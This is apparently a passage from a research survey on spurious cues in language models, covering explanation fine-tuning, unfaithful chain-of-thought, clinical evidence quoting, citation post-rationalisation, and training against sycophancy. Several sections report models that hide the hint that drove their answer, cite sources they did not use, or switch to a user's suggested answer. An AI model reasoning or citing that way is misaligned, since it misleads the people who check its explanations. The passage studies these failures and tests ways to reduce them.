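Human-written explanations lowered the HANS scores of four of the five models. ChatGPT's explanations raised all five scores when it was first shown a few human-written examples. Without those examples, its explanations raised only Zephyr's score. He et al. don't report HANS scores separately for the two labels, so some of these gains could come from the same shift away from "entailment" that inflated LLaMA2-13B's score.

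### Training models to write explanations

If explanations in a prompt can help, training a model to write its own explanations might help more, but two studies of this idea reached nearly opposite conclusions.

In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) fine-tuned six small models on SNLI, with and without human explanations of the labels. They tested the models on HANS, on pairs that people had edited to change the label, and on "hard" SNLI pairs in which the known cues point to the wrong answer. With little training data, the explanations made the BART and GPT2 models more robust. With more data, they worsened at least some of the measures for every model except BART-Large. Both T5 models did worse on HANS with explanations, regardless of the amount of training data.

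Even the good results were small. BART-Large, trained on 1,000 examples, gained 2.0 points on the hard pairs, from 73.8%. Its score on HANS rose by only 0.4 points from 50.2%, so it was still near chance. The content of the explanations mattered on the hard pairs. When Ross and colleagues shuffled the explanations among the examples, accuracy on those pairs fell by 2.5 points instead of rising. The benefits were less consistent on a second task, answering common-sense questions.

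Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) found much larger effects in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*. They chose 1,000 training examples so that a cue always matched the label. With input length as the cue, for instance, every entailment was long and every non-entailment was short. The other cues were a present-tense first verb, a plural first noun, and membership in a cluster of similar texts, which a person would struggle to spot. They then tested the models on data without the correlation. The results below are for GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on a two-label version of SNLI.

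| Measure | Answer only | Explanation, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no planted cue | 91.6% | 89.2% |
| Accuracy, average over four planted cues | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| Correlation between predictions and cue | 0.49 | 0.18 |

Explanations also raised accuracy by an average of 10.0 points on a fact-checking task and 2.5 points on detecting offensive posts. They made no real difference on choosing the more plausible of two sentences, but GPT-3 had hardly picked up the cues on that task even without explanations.

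The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Ross and colleagues | Ludan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 140 to 774 million parameters | 110 million to 175 billion |
| Training examples | 1,000 to 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Place of the explanation | After the answer | Before the answer |
| Cue | Already in the data, imperfect | Planted, right every time |
| Tests | HANS, edited pairs, hard pairs | Ordinary data without the planted correlation |

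Differences in cue strength probably explain much of the disagreement. Ludan and colleagues varied the strength of one cue and found that explanations helped only when its correlation with the label exceeded 0.8. Natural cues are usually much weaker. The strongest overlap pattern that Ravuru and Srivastava found in MultiNLI had an odds ratio of 3.5, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.3 if the cue and the label each split the data in half. At that strength, explanations slightly reduce accuracy, and there is little harm for them to prevent.

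Both studies found larger benefits in larger models. The smallest GPT-3, with 2.7 billion parameters, gained only 1.8 points on average with a planted cue and lost 13.2 without one. The BART and T5 models in Ludan and colleagues' experiments, which are about as small as Ross and colleagues' models, relied less on the cues but did not become more accurate.

Neither study compared putting the answer before the explanation with putting it after. The order seems likely to matter, because an explanation that follows the answer can't inform it and can only affect what the model learns in training. In a control by Ludan and colleagues, explanations shuffled among examples with the same label still raised GPT-3's accuracy by 2.9 points, compared with 10.3 for explanations matched to their own examples. This suggests that reasoning is only part of what helped. They suggest that having to write anything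 at all may make the model rely less on the cue, but they did not test this.

GPT-3 can also write the explanations itself if it is given ten human examples and the correct label. The gain on inference was then 10.1 points, compared with 13.1 for human-written explanations. This approach therefore takes fairly little effort for a developer who has a large model and a strong cue they haven't identified. The evidence gives little reason to use it with a small model or a weak cue.

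### Answers that bypass the reasoning

Written steps can fail to block a cue even when the steps are correct. When a model produces its answer y, it has both the question q and its own reasoning r in front of it, so the answer comes from

p(y | q, r).

This expression does not require the model to use r. The model can answer from a cue in q and ignore the reasoning, or write reasoning to justify an answer it was already likely to give, such as one that the user suggested. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) proposes a test that, like a counterfactual pair, compares the model's answers with and without a hint in the prompt. The reasoning counts as a shortcut if the answer is right with the hint and wrong without it.

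*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a harmless case in which researchers could look inside the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 by combining ordinary addition with something like a lookup table, which gave the rough result of adding a number near 36 to one near 60. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, but left out the lookup. A model could leave out a spurious cue in the same way.

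Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied how models learn to skip their own steps. They trained small networks on sums like

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96,

where the arithmetic wraps around at 97, so that −1 becomes 96. Suppose someone now replaces the 18 in the middle step with 50. A network that uses the step will answer 31. One that skips it and works from the original sum will still answer 96.

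Networks trained on clean data used the middle step, although skipping it would have given the same training error. Wang and colleagues then replaced some of the middle steps with random numbers. The networks kept using the middle steps up to a certain level of noise, then quickly switched to skipping them. When the original sum contained little noise, they kept using the middle step even when it was slightly less reliable than the sum. The proposed explanation is that finishing from the middle step is simpler, because it takes one operation and starting again takes two. Lengthening the original sum, which makes skipping harder, made skipping less common.

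The same reasoning is less encouraging for inference tests, where matching words is far easier than working out who did what to whom, so simplicity would favour bypassing the analysis. This extrapolates from three-layer networks doing arithmetic, but examples from language models also support it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025) gives cases in which small models, after standard training on written reasoning, produced steps with no causal connection to their answers.

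### Giving the steps more weight

In October 2026, Yamaguchi (2026), in *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding*, tried to close the bypass without any training. Context-aware decoding is an existing method for making a model rely more on a document it has been given [sic]. Yamaguchi applied it to the model's own reasoning. The model works out the probability of each possible next word of the answer twice, once with the reasoning and once from the question alone, and combines them:

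p̂(y) ∝ p(y | q, r) × (p(y | q, r) / p(y | q))^α.

The ratio is above one for words that the reasoning makes more likely, and α sets how much weight the ratio gets. When α is 0, the formula gives ordinary chain-of-thought answers.

Suppose that a model has correctly reasoned its way to "not entailment", but overlap still pulls it towards "entailment". With the reasoning, it gives the two answers probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and from the question alone 0.1 and 0.9. With α at 1, the scores are

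- not entailment: 0.4 × (0.4 / 0.1) = 1.6
- entailment: 0.6 × (0.6 / 0.9) = 0.4

After rescaling, "not entailment" has a probability of 0.8, so the model gives the right answer. This method divides by the question-only predictions, whereas product-of-experts training multiplies by a cue-only model's predictions. The question-only predictions isolate cues less precisely than a cue-only model's do, because they reflect the model's legitimate knowledge as well as any cue.

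Yamaguchi set α to 1 after trying six values on 1,000 training problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics questions. Larger values made the answers depend more on the reasoning but eventually lowered accuracy. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. Both methods used the same written reasoning.

| Test | Direct answer | Chain of thought | With context-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 50.1% | 89.2% | 89.9% |
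| MATH | 1.7% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 71.3% | 78.3% | 80.1% |
| AQuA-RAT | 58.9% | 68.5% | 70.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 35.3% | 50.2% | 52.3% |

The gains are about one to two points, except on MATH. All seven models Yamaguchi tested on GSM8K improved, by 0.5 to 2.0 points, and the method added only 1.5% to the running time.

Replacing the model's reasoning shows the method's effect more directly. Given reasoning from an unrelated problem, Qwen3-8B still answered 43.4% of GSM8K correctly under ordinary decoding, so it was often ignoring that reasoning. Context-aware decoding lowered its accuracy to 27.8%. With the correct reasoning from the dataset, context-aware decoding raised accuracy slightly, from 94.9% to 95.8%. Multiplying the two sets of probabilities instead of dividing them had the opposite effect, making the model less sensitive to its reasoning.

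The method can correct a wrong answer only when the reasoning before it is right. An annotator checked the reasoning for all 1,319 test problems and found it correct in 1,201. Ordinary decoding still gave the wrong answer to 33 of these, and the new method fixed 10 of them without making any right answers wrong. In the other 118 problems, where the reasoning was wrong, the method changed no outcome.

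This limits what it could do for the cues in Shortcut Suite. Gemini-Pro's mistake about the professor was in the written reasoning, and giving that reasoning more weight would make the wrong answer more certain. Yamaguchi also did not test any named or planted cue. The paper defines a query shortcut as any answer that comes from the question without passing through the steps, and such an answer may be sound if the model can do the sum without writing out the steps. The results show that answers came to depend more on the reasoning, which is useful, but they don't show that any spurious cue lost its influence.

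### Cues in hidden reasoning

Some models do not write out their intermediate steps. In COCONUT (chain of continuous thought), the model feeds its internal state back into itself for several steps instead of producing words. Training gradually replaces the written steps with these hidden ones. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked whether the hidden steps affect the answer, then planted cues to see whether the models would follow them.

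The first experiment swapped the reasoning steps between different questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. If the model's answers depend on the steps, its accuracy should fall sharply when the steps come from another question.

| Model | Accuracy with written steps, before → after swap | Accuracy with hidden steps, before → after swap |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% |
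| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 39.7% → 40.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% |

The models depended much more on written steps than on hidden ones. Swapping the written steps changed 53% to 75% of answers, while swapping the hidden steps changed 8% to 23%. COCONUT therefore seems to usually bypass its hidden steps, at least on this exam.

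To plant the first cue, Zhang and colleagues trained LLaMA 3 8B on MMLU questions in which option C was the right answer about 75% of the time. In the test questions, the right answers were spread evenly across the options. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, but when the model got a question wrong, it chose C about 70% of the time, compared with about 30% after training on balanced data.

The second cue was a passage placed before each question in HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. The passage was full of material about the right answer but didn't state it. A model trained without such passages scored slightly above 60% whichever answer the passage pointed to. A model trained with them scored nearly 100% when the passage pointed to the right answer, almost zero when it pointed to a wrong one, and 13% when there was no passage. This is extreme cue following,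 and the 13% score shows that the model had also lost most of its ability to answer without the cue.

Zhang and colleagues blame the hidden reasoning. They point out that in the first pass through the training data, when all the steps were written out, about 20% of answers on the misleading test matched the planted wrong answer. From the second pass, when hidden steps began to replace the written ones, close to 100% did. But by then the model had also seen every planted cue twice. They don't report training a model on written steps for just as long with the same passages, which would be needed to separate the two explanations. GPT-3 lost 20 points to perfect cues after ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, so a model might well learn this cue with or without hidden steps.

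## Clinical notes and the requirement to quote evidence

Developers can ask a model to quote the words in the input that support its answer, which are easier to check than its reasoning. This safeguard is attractive for medical records, where a spurious cue can lead to a false statement about a patient in a database.

*Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (Sakib, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied one such false statement, that a patient uses drugs. The notes came from the MIMIC-III part of SHAC, a corpus of social-history sections from hospital records. The model first picks out any words about drug use, then chooses between current use, past use, and none or unknown. The spurious cues were records of drinking and smoking. The main measure was the false positive rate, the share of patients with no recorded drug use whom the model labelled as current or past users. The table gives this rate for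 Llama 3.1 70B.

| Prompt | Drinkers | Others | Smokers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 66.2% | 28.8% | 61.1% | 29.8% |
| Three examples | 48.3% | 11.7% | 36.4% | 18.0% |
| Up to eight examples | 45.5% | 10.8% | 30.2% | 20.0% |
| Warning | 40.7% | 5.4% | 29.6% | 11.2% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 33.8% | 6.8% | 25.9% | 10.7% |

The warning was an instruction to use only explicitly stated information and never to infer one behaviour from another. It cut false positives for drug use by similar amounts among drinkers and non-drinkers, so the gap between them only fell from 37 points to 35. The model had mostly become less likely to report drug use overall. The gap between smokers and non-smokers shrank from 31 points to 18, but three examples without a warning shrank it just as much.

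Step-by-step reasoning did best for drinkers, with a gap of 27 points. That prompt also included the three examples, so the fair comparison is with 48.3% rather than the 66.2% that Sakib and colleagues use. On that basis, reasoning lowered the rate for drinkers by 14 points. The reduction was 19 points for a medical version of Llama and 34 for Qwen-72B. Fine-tuning a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, also lowered its rate for drinkers, from 73.1% to 32.4%.

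Deleting the mentions of alcohol from the notes tested whether the cue itself caused the errors. The 70-billion-parameter model's rate for drinkers fell from 66.2% to 55.2%. The mentions clearly matter, but they explain only 11 of the 37 points. Drinkers' notes probably differ from other notes in further ways, and many also mention smoking, which was not deleted.

The samples are small. The percentages imply 145 drinkers without recorded drug use, 104 men and 41 women. Llama falsely labelled 71.2% of these men and 53.7% of these women as using drugs. The patient's sex could be a second spurious cue, but Qwen-72B made more mistakes on the women.

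A bigger problem is that the study reports only false positives. Sakib and colleagues chose this measure because a false record of drug use can stigmatise a patient, but a model that always answered "none" would get a perfect score. We don't know how many real drug users each prompt caused the model to miss, so the results can't establish selectivity. None of the prompts required a quotation either.

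### Three forms of evidence requirement

Suppose a note reads "Drinks six beers a day. Smokes. Lives with his brother." It doesn't mention drugs, so the right answer is "unknown". Let x be the note, e the quoted evidence and y the answer. A developer can arrange the three in different ways:

| Form | Order of steps | Text available for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, then quote | y from p(y \| x), then e from p(e \| x, y) | The whole note |
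| Quote, then answer | e from p(e \| x), then y from p(y \| x, e) | The whole note and the quote |
| Two stages | e from p(e \| x), then y from p(y \| e) in a separate call | The quote alone |

If the answer comes first, the model may write "current drug use" and then quote "Drinks six beers a day" as evidence. The quote is genuine, so it passes any check for exact wording. But like any explanation written after the answer, it may only justify what the model has already written. The instruction to quote can still affect the answer, because the model reads it before answering and may respond more cautiously.

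Requiring a quote first can reveal that no sentence mentions drugs. But the mention of beer is still in the model's context when it answers, and the answer may not follow from the quote, just as it may not follow from the model's written reasoning. The pipeline in the 2025 study has the same weakness, because its first step extracts the words about drug use but its second step processes the whole note again.

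Only the two-stage system can stop the cue from reaching the answer. If the first stage finds nothing about drugs, the second stage never receives the sentence about beer. But if the first stage extracts that sentence, the cue gets through, and the second stage has no other text to check it against. The first stage can also create new errors, for instance by copying "heroin use" out of "no history of heroin use".

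Whether a model quotes evidence before or after answering seems to have a limited effect on ordinary accuracy. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) compared the two orders on five datasets. GPT-4's accuracy differed significantly on three of them, mostly in favour of answering first, while Gemini 1.5 showed no significant difference. Requiring evidence in either order raised GPT-4's accuracy by 7.9 points on one dataset and 5.0 on another, with little effect on the other three. These scores are in-distribution, so they don't measure whether either order reduces reliance on spurious cues.

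### Citations that fit the answer

A citation can be correct without being faithful. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation faithful only if the answer depended on the cited document. A model that already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany can answer from memory and then cite whichever document agrees, which the paper calls post-rationalisation. The model might even cite a document about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears there.

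Shared words do attract citations in this way. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave Qwen2.5-7B five passages per question and had it cite one passage for every sentence of its answer. They then copied four words from the answer into a passage the model had not cited, and asked the question again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker, and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary.

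This happened for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and for 2.9% on a set drawn from other web pages. The model cited none of those passages for those claims once the four words were removed, so the words caused the change. Three models trained from the same base by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers were no more faithful. Word overlap, the cue behind the failures on HANS, can therefore mislead a model when it chooses evidence as well as when it answers.

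Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, looked for answers that came from memory. They replaced a fact, usually a date, with a false one throughout the passages and repeated the question. A model that still gives the original answer can't have taken it from the passages. The six models did this in 1.2% to 15.7% of classifiable answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 4.6% when the false date was a few years off to 16.3% when it was more than a century off.

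Qwen2.5-7B attached a citation to all 35 of its answers from memory and to 96% of its answers from the passages, so readers couldn't use the presence of a citation to tell which answers came from memory. An automatic check for whether the cited passage supports the answer scored 0.53 at telling the two kinds apart, where 0.5 is chance, even though none of the passages cited for the 35 answers from memory contained the date given in the answer.

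Good evidence can also accompany a wrong answer. The tool in *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) picks out relevant passages for a classifier, and it often finds them even when the classifier's answer is wrong.

### Quotes from trial abstracts

*Show Your Work* (Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues, 2026), first posted on the preprint server medRxiv in March 2026, tested a quote requirement on three commercial models. The models were given the titles and abstracts of 200 cancer trials and had to label each trial as admitting patients with localised disease, metastatic disease, both or neither, or as "unclear". In one condition they gave only the label, and in the other they added a verbatim quote from the abstract on a second line. Each model processed every abstract three times in each condition.

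| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, label only → with quote | 86.2% → 84.3% | 98.3% → 92.8% | 96.0% → 94.5% |
| Accuracy, label only → with quote | 78.5% → 77.5% | 93.0% → 91.0% | 78.5% → 72.5% |
| Macro F1, label only → with quote | 0.910 → 0.916 | 0.933 → 0.945 | 0.828 → 0.777 |
| Runs with an exact quote | 83.3% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Answers whose quote supports the label | 74–79% | 48–59% | 67–74% |

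Coverage is the share of runs with a usable label other than "unclear". Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the four labels over those runs only. Accuracy uses the majority answer from the three runs and evidently counts abstentions as errors, which explains why GPT-5.2 has an accuracy of only 78.5% but an F1 of 0.91.

Requiring a quote made all three models abstain slightly more often. Only Claude's fall in accuracy was statistically significant. Because the models gave the label before the quote, any effect on the labels must have come from the instruction to quote.

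Windisch and colleagues neither planted a spurious cue in the abstracts nor measured reliance on an existing one, so their experiment can't show whether quoting makes a model less likely to follow such a cue. It does show that a quote can be exact without supporting the label. Very few quotes were inexact, and most of the gap in the table's first column of coverage and exact quotes comes from abstentions. But only about half of the quotes from Gemini, the most accurate of the three models, supported the label.

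Those judgements came from a second call to a language model, which was given only the label and the quote. This adapts the two-stage system as a filter. For example, the judge should reject "Drinks six beers a day" as evidence for "current drug use". Keeping only the supported answers raised Claude's F1 from 0.777 to between 0.856 and 0.917, depending on the judge, but discarded about 30% of its answers. That could be worthwhile where staff can review the discarded answers. The judges' accuracy is uncertain because nobody compared their judgements with those of medical experts.

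Some of the models' errors may also be correct readings of incomplete abstracts. The most common error was to label a trial "metastatic" when it admitted patients with either localised or metastatic disease. The two human annotators initially disagreed on nine trials. In seven of these, the abstract mentioned only metastatic disease, but the full paper showed that the trial also admitted patients with localised disease.

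Other recent results confirm that finding the right answer and finding the right evidence are partly separate skills. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested models on contracts. GPT-5.2 reached the right verdict 80.8% of the time, against 74.7% for a small Qwen model without further training, but both had the same F1 score, 0.493, for agreement with the passages that people had marked as evidence. Newer models are not always better at providing evidence. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), the quotes strictly supported 79.0% of clinical claims from GPT-5-mini but only 62.4% of those from the later GPT-5.4-mini.

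### Extract-then-predict models

Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested the two-stage design on deliberately misleading text in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, using pairs of BERT models. One model, the extractor, selects sentences or words from the input, and the other predicts the label from that selection alone. They trained the two together, usually without marking the relevant text for the extractor.

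At test time they added a distractor, a sentence that resembled the evidence but left the right answer unchanged. For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", for example, they added "Jason Bourne was unmarried" to the article. The table compares one of the extract-then-predict models with a standard BERT model that reads the whole input. The SQuAD figures are F1 scores and the rest are accuracies.

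| Task | Reads everything, before → after distractor | Extract-then-predict, before → after distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Checking claims (FEVER) | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 |
| Questions on a passage (MultiRC) | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 |
| Questions on a passage (SQuAD) | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 |
| Beer reviews (appearance) | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 |
| Hotel reviews (cleanliness) | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 |

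Extraction reduced the damage from the attack on four of the five tasks, but it was clearly worthwhile on only two. On SQuAD, the extract-then-predict model scored so much lower before the attack that it was still behind afterward. On MultiRC, it was less than a point ahead after the attack.

Chen and colleagues then examined what the extractor had selected on FEVER, with the distractor at the start of the passage:

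| Selected text | Share of items | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence but not the distractor | 32% | 91.1% |
| Both | 34% | 83.3% |
| Neither | 12% | 77.7% |
| The distractor but not the evidence | 22% | 73.6% |

The extractor selected the distractor on more than half of the items, and accuracy was lowest when it also missed the evidence. Harder items could explain some of the difference, but the pattern is consistent with the protection depending on excluding the distractor.

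In the hotel reviews, when the distractor was "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean", the extractor selected the adjective 98.5% of the time, apparently because it had learned to select words about cleanliness, whatever they described. The second model then received a misleading word with little context to correct it, and was less accurate than the model that received the full review. In a clinical note, an extractor that has learned to select any mention of substance use would likewise pass the mention of beer to the second model.

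Training the extractor on passages that people had marked as evidence helped it find the right evidence more often, but it also selected the distractor on 88% of the FEVER items, up from 56%. On SQuAD, a distractor at the beginning of the passage lowered the F1 score from 77.1 to 40.9, while one at the end lowered it only to 72.1.

Chen and colleagues inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and penalised the extractor for selecting them. This raised accuracy on the attacked FEVER items from 82.6% to 87.0%, almost the level without a distractor, and the extractor selected the distractor on only 9% of items. Because the random sentences were unrelated to the passages, the extractor seems to have learned to leave out foreign text in general. The training might work less well on cues that belong in the document, such as a patient's drinking.

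An extractor can also learn spurious correlations during training. In *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) inserted meaningless words that changed the selected text but not the prediction.

With current language models, a developer can build a two-stage system from prompts alone. *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023) describes one in which the first call rewrites the input without its irrelevant parts and the second call answers from the rewritten version. *Causal Evidence Extraction and Triangulation in Crisis Reports using Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar division for humanitarian reports, labelling causal relations from extracted snippets. Trying this on the drug-use notes would take little work, since the pipeline already extracts the relevant words and would only have to withhold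 the rest of the note from the second step. The test would need to count missed cases as well as false positives.

### Correcting answers from the model's layers

In October 2026, three of the researchers behind the drug-use study proposed a method that requires neither quotes nor knowledge of the cue. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (TGS; Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) uses the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" at each layer to determine whether to adjust the answer. It changes only the final scores of those two words, not the activity inside the layers.

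1. At each layer, subtract the score for "No" from the score for "Yes". Record this margin at an early layer, mₑ, where the model first seems to commit itself, and at the last layer, mₗ.
2. If the two margins have opposite signs, leave the answer alone.
3. If they have the same sign and the preference has grown by more than a threshold τ, reinforce it by setting the correction c to mₑ.
4. If they have the same sign but the preference has not grown that much, oppose an early "Yes" by setting c to −mₑ. Leave an early "No" alone.
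5. Replace the final margin m with m + 2αc, where α sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose the early margin is 0.4 and the final margin is 0.3, with α and τ both set to 0.5, as in the main experiment. The model leans towards "Yes", but the preference has not grown. The correction is −0.4, so the new margin is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 and the answer becomes "No".

In the main test, Llama 3.1 8B had to decide whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. Each prompt had two versions, one stating that the patient was male and the other that the patient was female. The table compares TGS against three changes to the prompt.

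| Method | Errors fixed | Right answers broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGS | 17.7% | 1.3% | +201 |
| Prompt: rely strictly on documented clinical findings | 12.9% | 2.8% | −126 |
| Prompt: be objective and evidence-based | 20.5% | 3.6% | −83 |
| Prompt: step-by-step reasoning | 35.7% | 47.5% | −6,206 |

Telling the model to rely on the evidence without making it produce any did more harm than good. TGS had a modest net gain of 201 correct answers, which is slightly more than one percentage point of the roughly 17,000 predictions the figures imply. It changed only 0.1% of the correct "Yes" answers to wrong ones, so nearly all of the errors it introduced were false positives.

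The result for step-by-step reasoning appears to contradict the 2025 study, where reasoning was the best prompt for drinkers. However, the two studies used different tasks, model sizes and measures of error. The earlier study counted only false positives, so it would have missed any harm to correct positive answers. The later one counts a reply as wrong if it matches none of the permitted answers, so some of the 47.5% could be formatting failures.

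TGS also made the model somewhat less sensitive to the stated gender. Across all 16 diseases, the share of summaries for which changing the gender changed the answer fell from 25.1% to 21.5%. For hypertension it fell from 53.5% to 38.0%, while for two diseases it rose by more than three points. The summaries stayed the same, so the stated gender could contradict their pronouns in one of the two versions. Some of the changed answers may come from that conflict.

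There is good evidence that the corrections target errors related to the cue. TGS fixed 19.8% of the errors that disappeared when the gender changed, but only 4.9% of those that occurred with both genders. When Sakib and colleagues instead pushed every wrong answer towards the right one by the same amount, they fixed similar shares of the two kinds of error, 13.7% and 14.8% respectively.

On the drug-use notes, TGS fixed 78.9% of the same model's errors and made 2.7% of its right answers wrong. Deleting the mentions of alcohol and smoking changed 31.7% of the model's answers before the correction and 16.8% after. Unlike the 2025 study, this one also counts drug users the model missed as errors, but it doesn't compare TGS with prompting on these notes. The results also depended on α, the strength of the correction. With α at 0.5, the value that worked best for the diseases, TGS broke slightly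 more answers than it fixed, so a hospital would need some labelled notes to set α. TGS also doesn't give clinicians a quotation to check.

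## A suggested answer in the prompt

A user who writes "I think the answer is B" gives a language model a cue toward B, whether or not B is right. Models often switch to the suggested answer, a tendency researchers call sycophancy, and change their written reasoning to match. In 2023, Miles Turpin and three colleagues showed that models argue for the answer a cue points to without mentioning the cue. In one test, every solved example in the prompt had option A as its right answer, and the models then justified option A in writing on a new question.

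In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) describe how GPT-3.5-Turbo answered a question about the effects of an oil spill. Without a cue, the model reasoned that spills usually reduce the nutrients available, and chose A. With a cue toward B, it argued that oil can break down and leave plants with more nutrients overall. Either argument could seem sound, so a reader could detect the cue's influence only by comparing the responses to the two prompts. Chua and colleagues also read 1,040 responses that had followed cues of various kinds. The original model mentioned the cue in 4% of responses when it was a suggested answer, and in none for most other kinds of cue.

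### Reasoning models

Newer models that write long reasoning before they answer acknowledge hints more often, but not reliably. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites an earlier test of six kinds of hint, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, with and without hints. One hint attributed a particular wrong answer to a Stanford professor. When this hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged it in its reasoning 53.9% of the time.

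That figure depends heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. It came from a judge that checked whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A looser check, which accepted any mention of what the professor believed, gave 97.3% for the same kind of hint. The models nearly always mentioned the professor's opinion but often did not present it as a reason for their answer. People who see only the final answer learn even less, since a keyword search across all the hints found a mention in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers.

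Models also disclose less when the cue arrives indirectly. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight reasoning models information about a user's preferences, such as liberal or conservative views. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output. All 15 models were less likely to disclose that they were tailoring their answer when the text came from a tool. They were also less likely to disclose this when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails.

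A model's reasoning can justify a ready-made answer even when the prompt doesn't suggest one. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly answered "no" both when asked whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina and when asked the reverse. It compared hemispheres in one case and dismissed the comparison as meaningless in the other. GPT-4o-mini systematically contradicted itself this way on 13% of 4,834 pairs of questions, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on 0.04%. These rates are much lower than the rates at which models fail to acknowledge hints, but they count only pairs on which a model was strongly inconsistent.

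### Training on the model's own clean reasoning

Chua and colleagues proposed bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which uses the model's behaviour without the cue as the example to follow:

1. Give the model a question without a cue, ask it to reason step by step, and save its response y.
2. Add a cue to the question, such as "I think the answer is B", that names an option chosen at random.
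3. Fine-tune the model to produce y when it sees the prompt with the cue, by minimising −log p(y | prompt with cue).

The method needs no correct answers, because y is the model's own earlier response, right or wrong. The suggested option is chosen at random, so it is sometimes correct. Chua and colleagues wanted the reasoning to be unrelated to the cue, and a cue that was always wrong would have taught the model to avoid the suggested option. They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 10,000 such examples, half with reasoning and half with only an answer, plus 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve its general abilities. They used 64 paraphrases of the cue and varied its position in the prompt.

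Their main measure is the biased reasoning rate:

P(cued wrong answer | prompt with cue) − P(same wrong answer | prompt without cue).

If a model chooses a particular wrong option 15% of the time without a cue and 38% of the time with one, its biased reasoning rate is 23%. Subtracting the first figure removes mistakes the model would have made anyway. The control model also trained on its own clean responses, but its training prompts contained no cue.

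| Cue | Original model | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (trained) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| "Are you sure?" after a right answer | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| A solved example with the wrong label | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| A black square beside the right answers in the examples | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| An argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of the answers | 51% | 48% | 49% |
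| Average of all eight held-out cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The test questions came from datasets the model had not trained on, so memorisation does not explain the fall from 23% to 3%. But about a third of the improvement is unrelated to cues, since the control accounts for 7 of the 20 points gained on the trained cue and 5 of the 16 gained on the held-out cues.

In the answer-order test, BCT barely changed how often the model reversed its verdict on which of two responses was better when the responses swapped places. Chua and colleagues suggest that BCT fails here because the prompt contains no piece of text for the model to learn to ignore. The average rate on held-out cues fell by 37% of its original value when the training cues were varied, but by only 20% when training used a single wording of the suggested answer.

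BCT also reduced the errors that human reviewers would find hardest to catch. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, 27.2% of the original model's responses gave a coherent, logically valid argument for the cued answer, compared with 15.1% after BCT.

### Training on activations and attention

BCT trains what the model writes. Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trains the model's internal state while it reads the prompt. At each layer ℓ and word position t, the model holds a list of numbers h, its activations. ACT minimises the average over layers and positions of

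‖h(ℓ, t; prompt with cue) − h₀(ℓ, t; prompt without cue)‖²,

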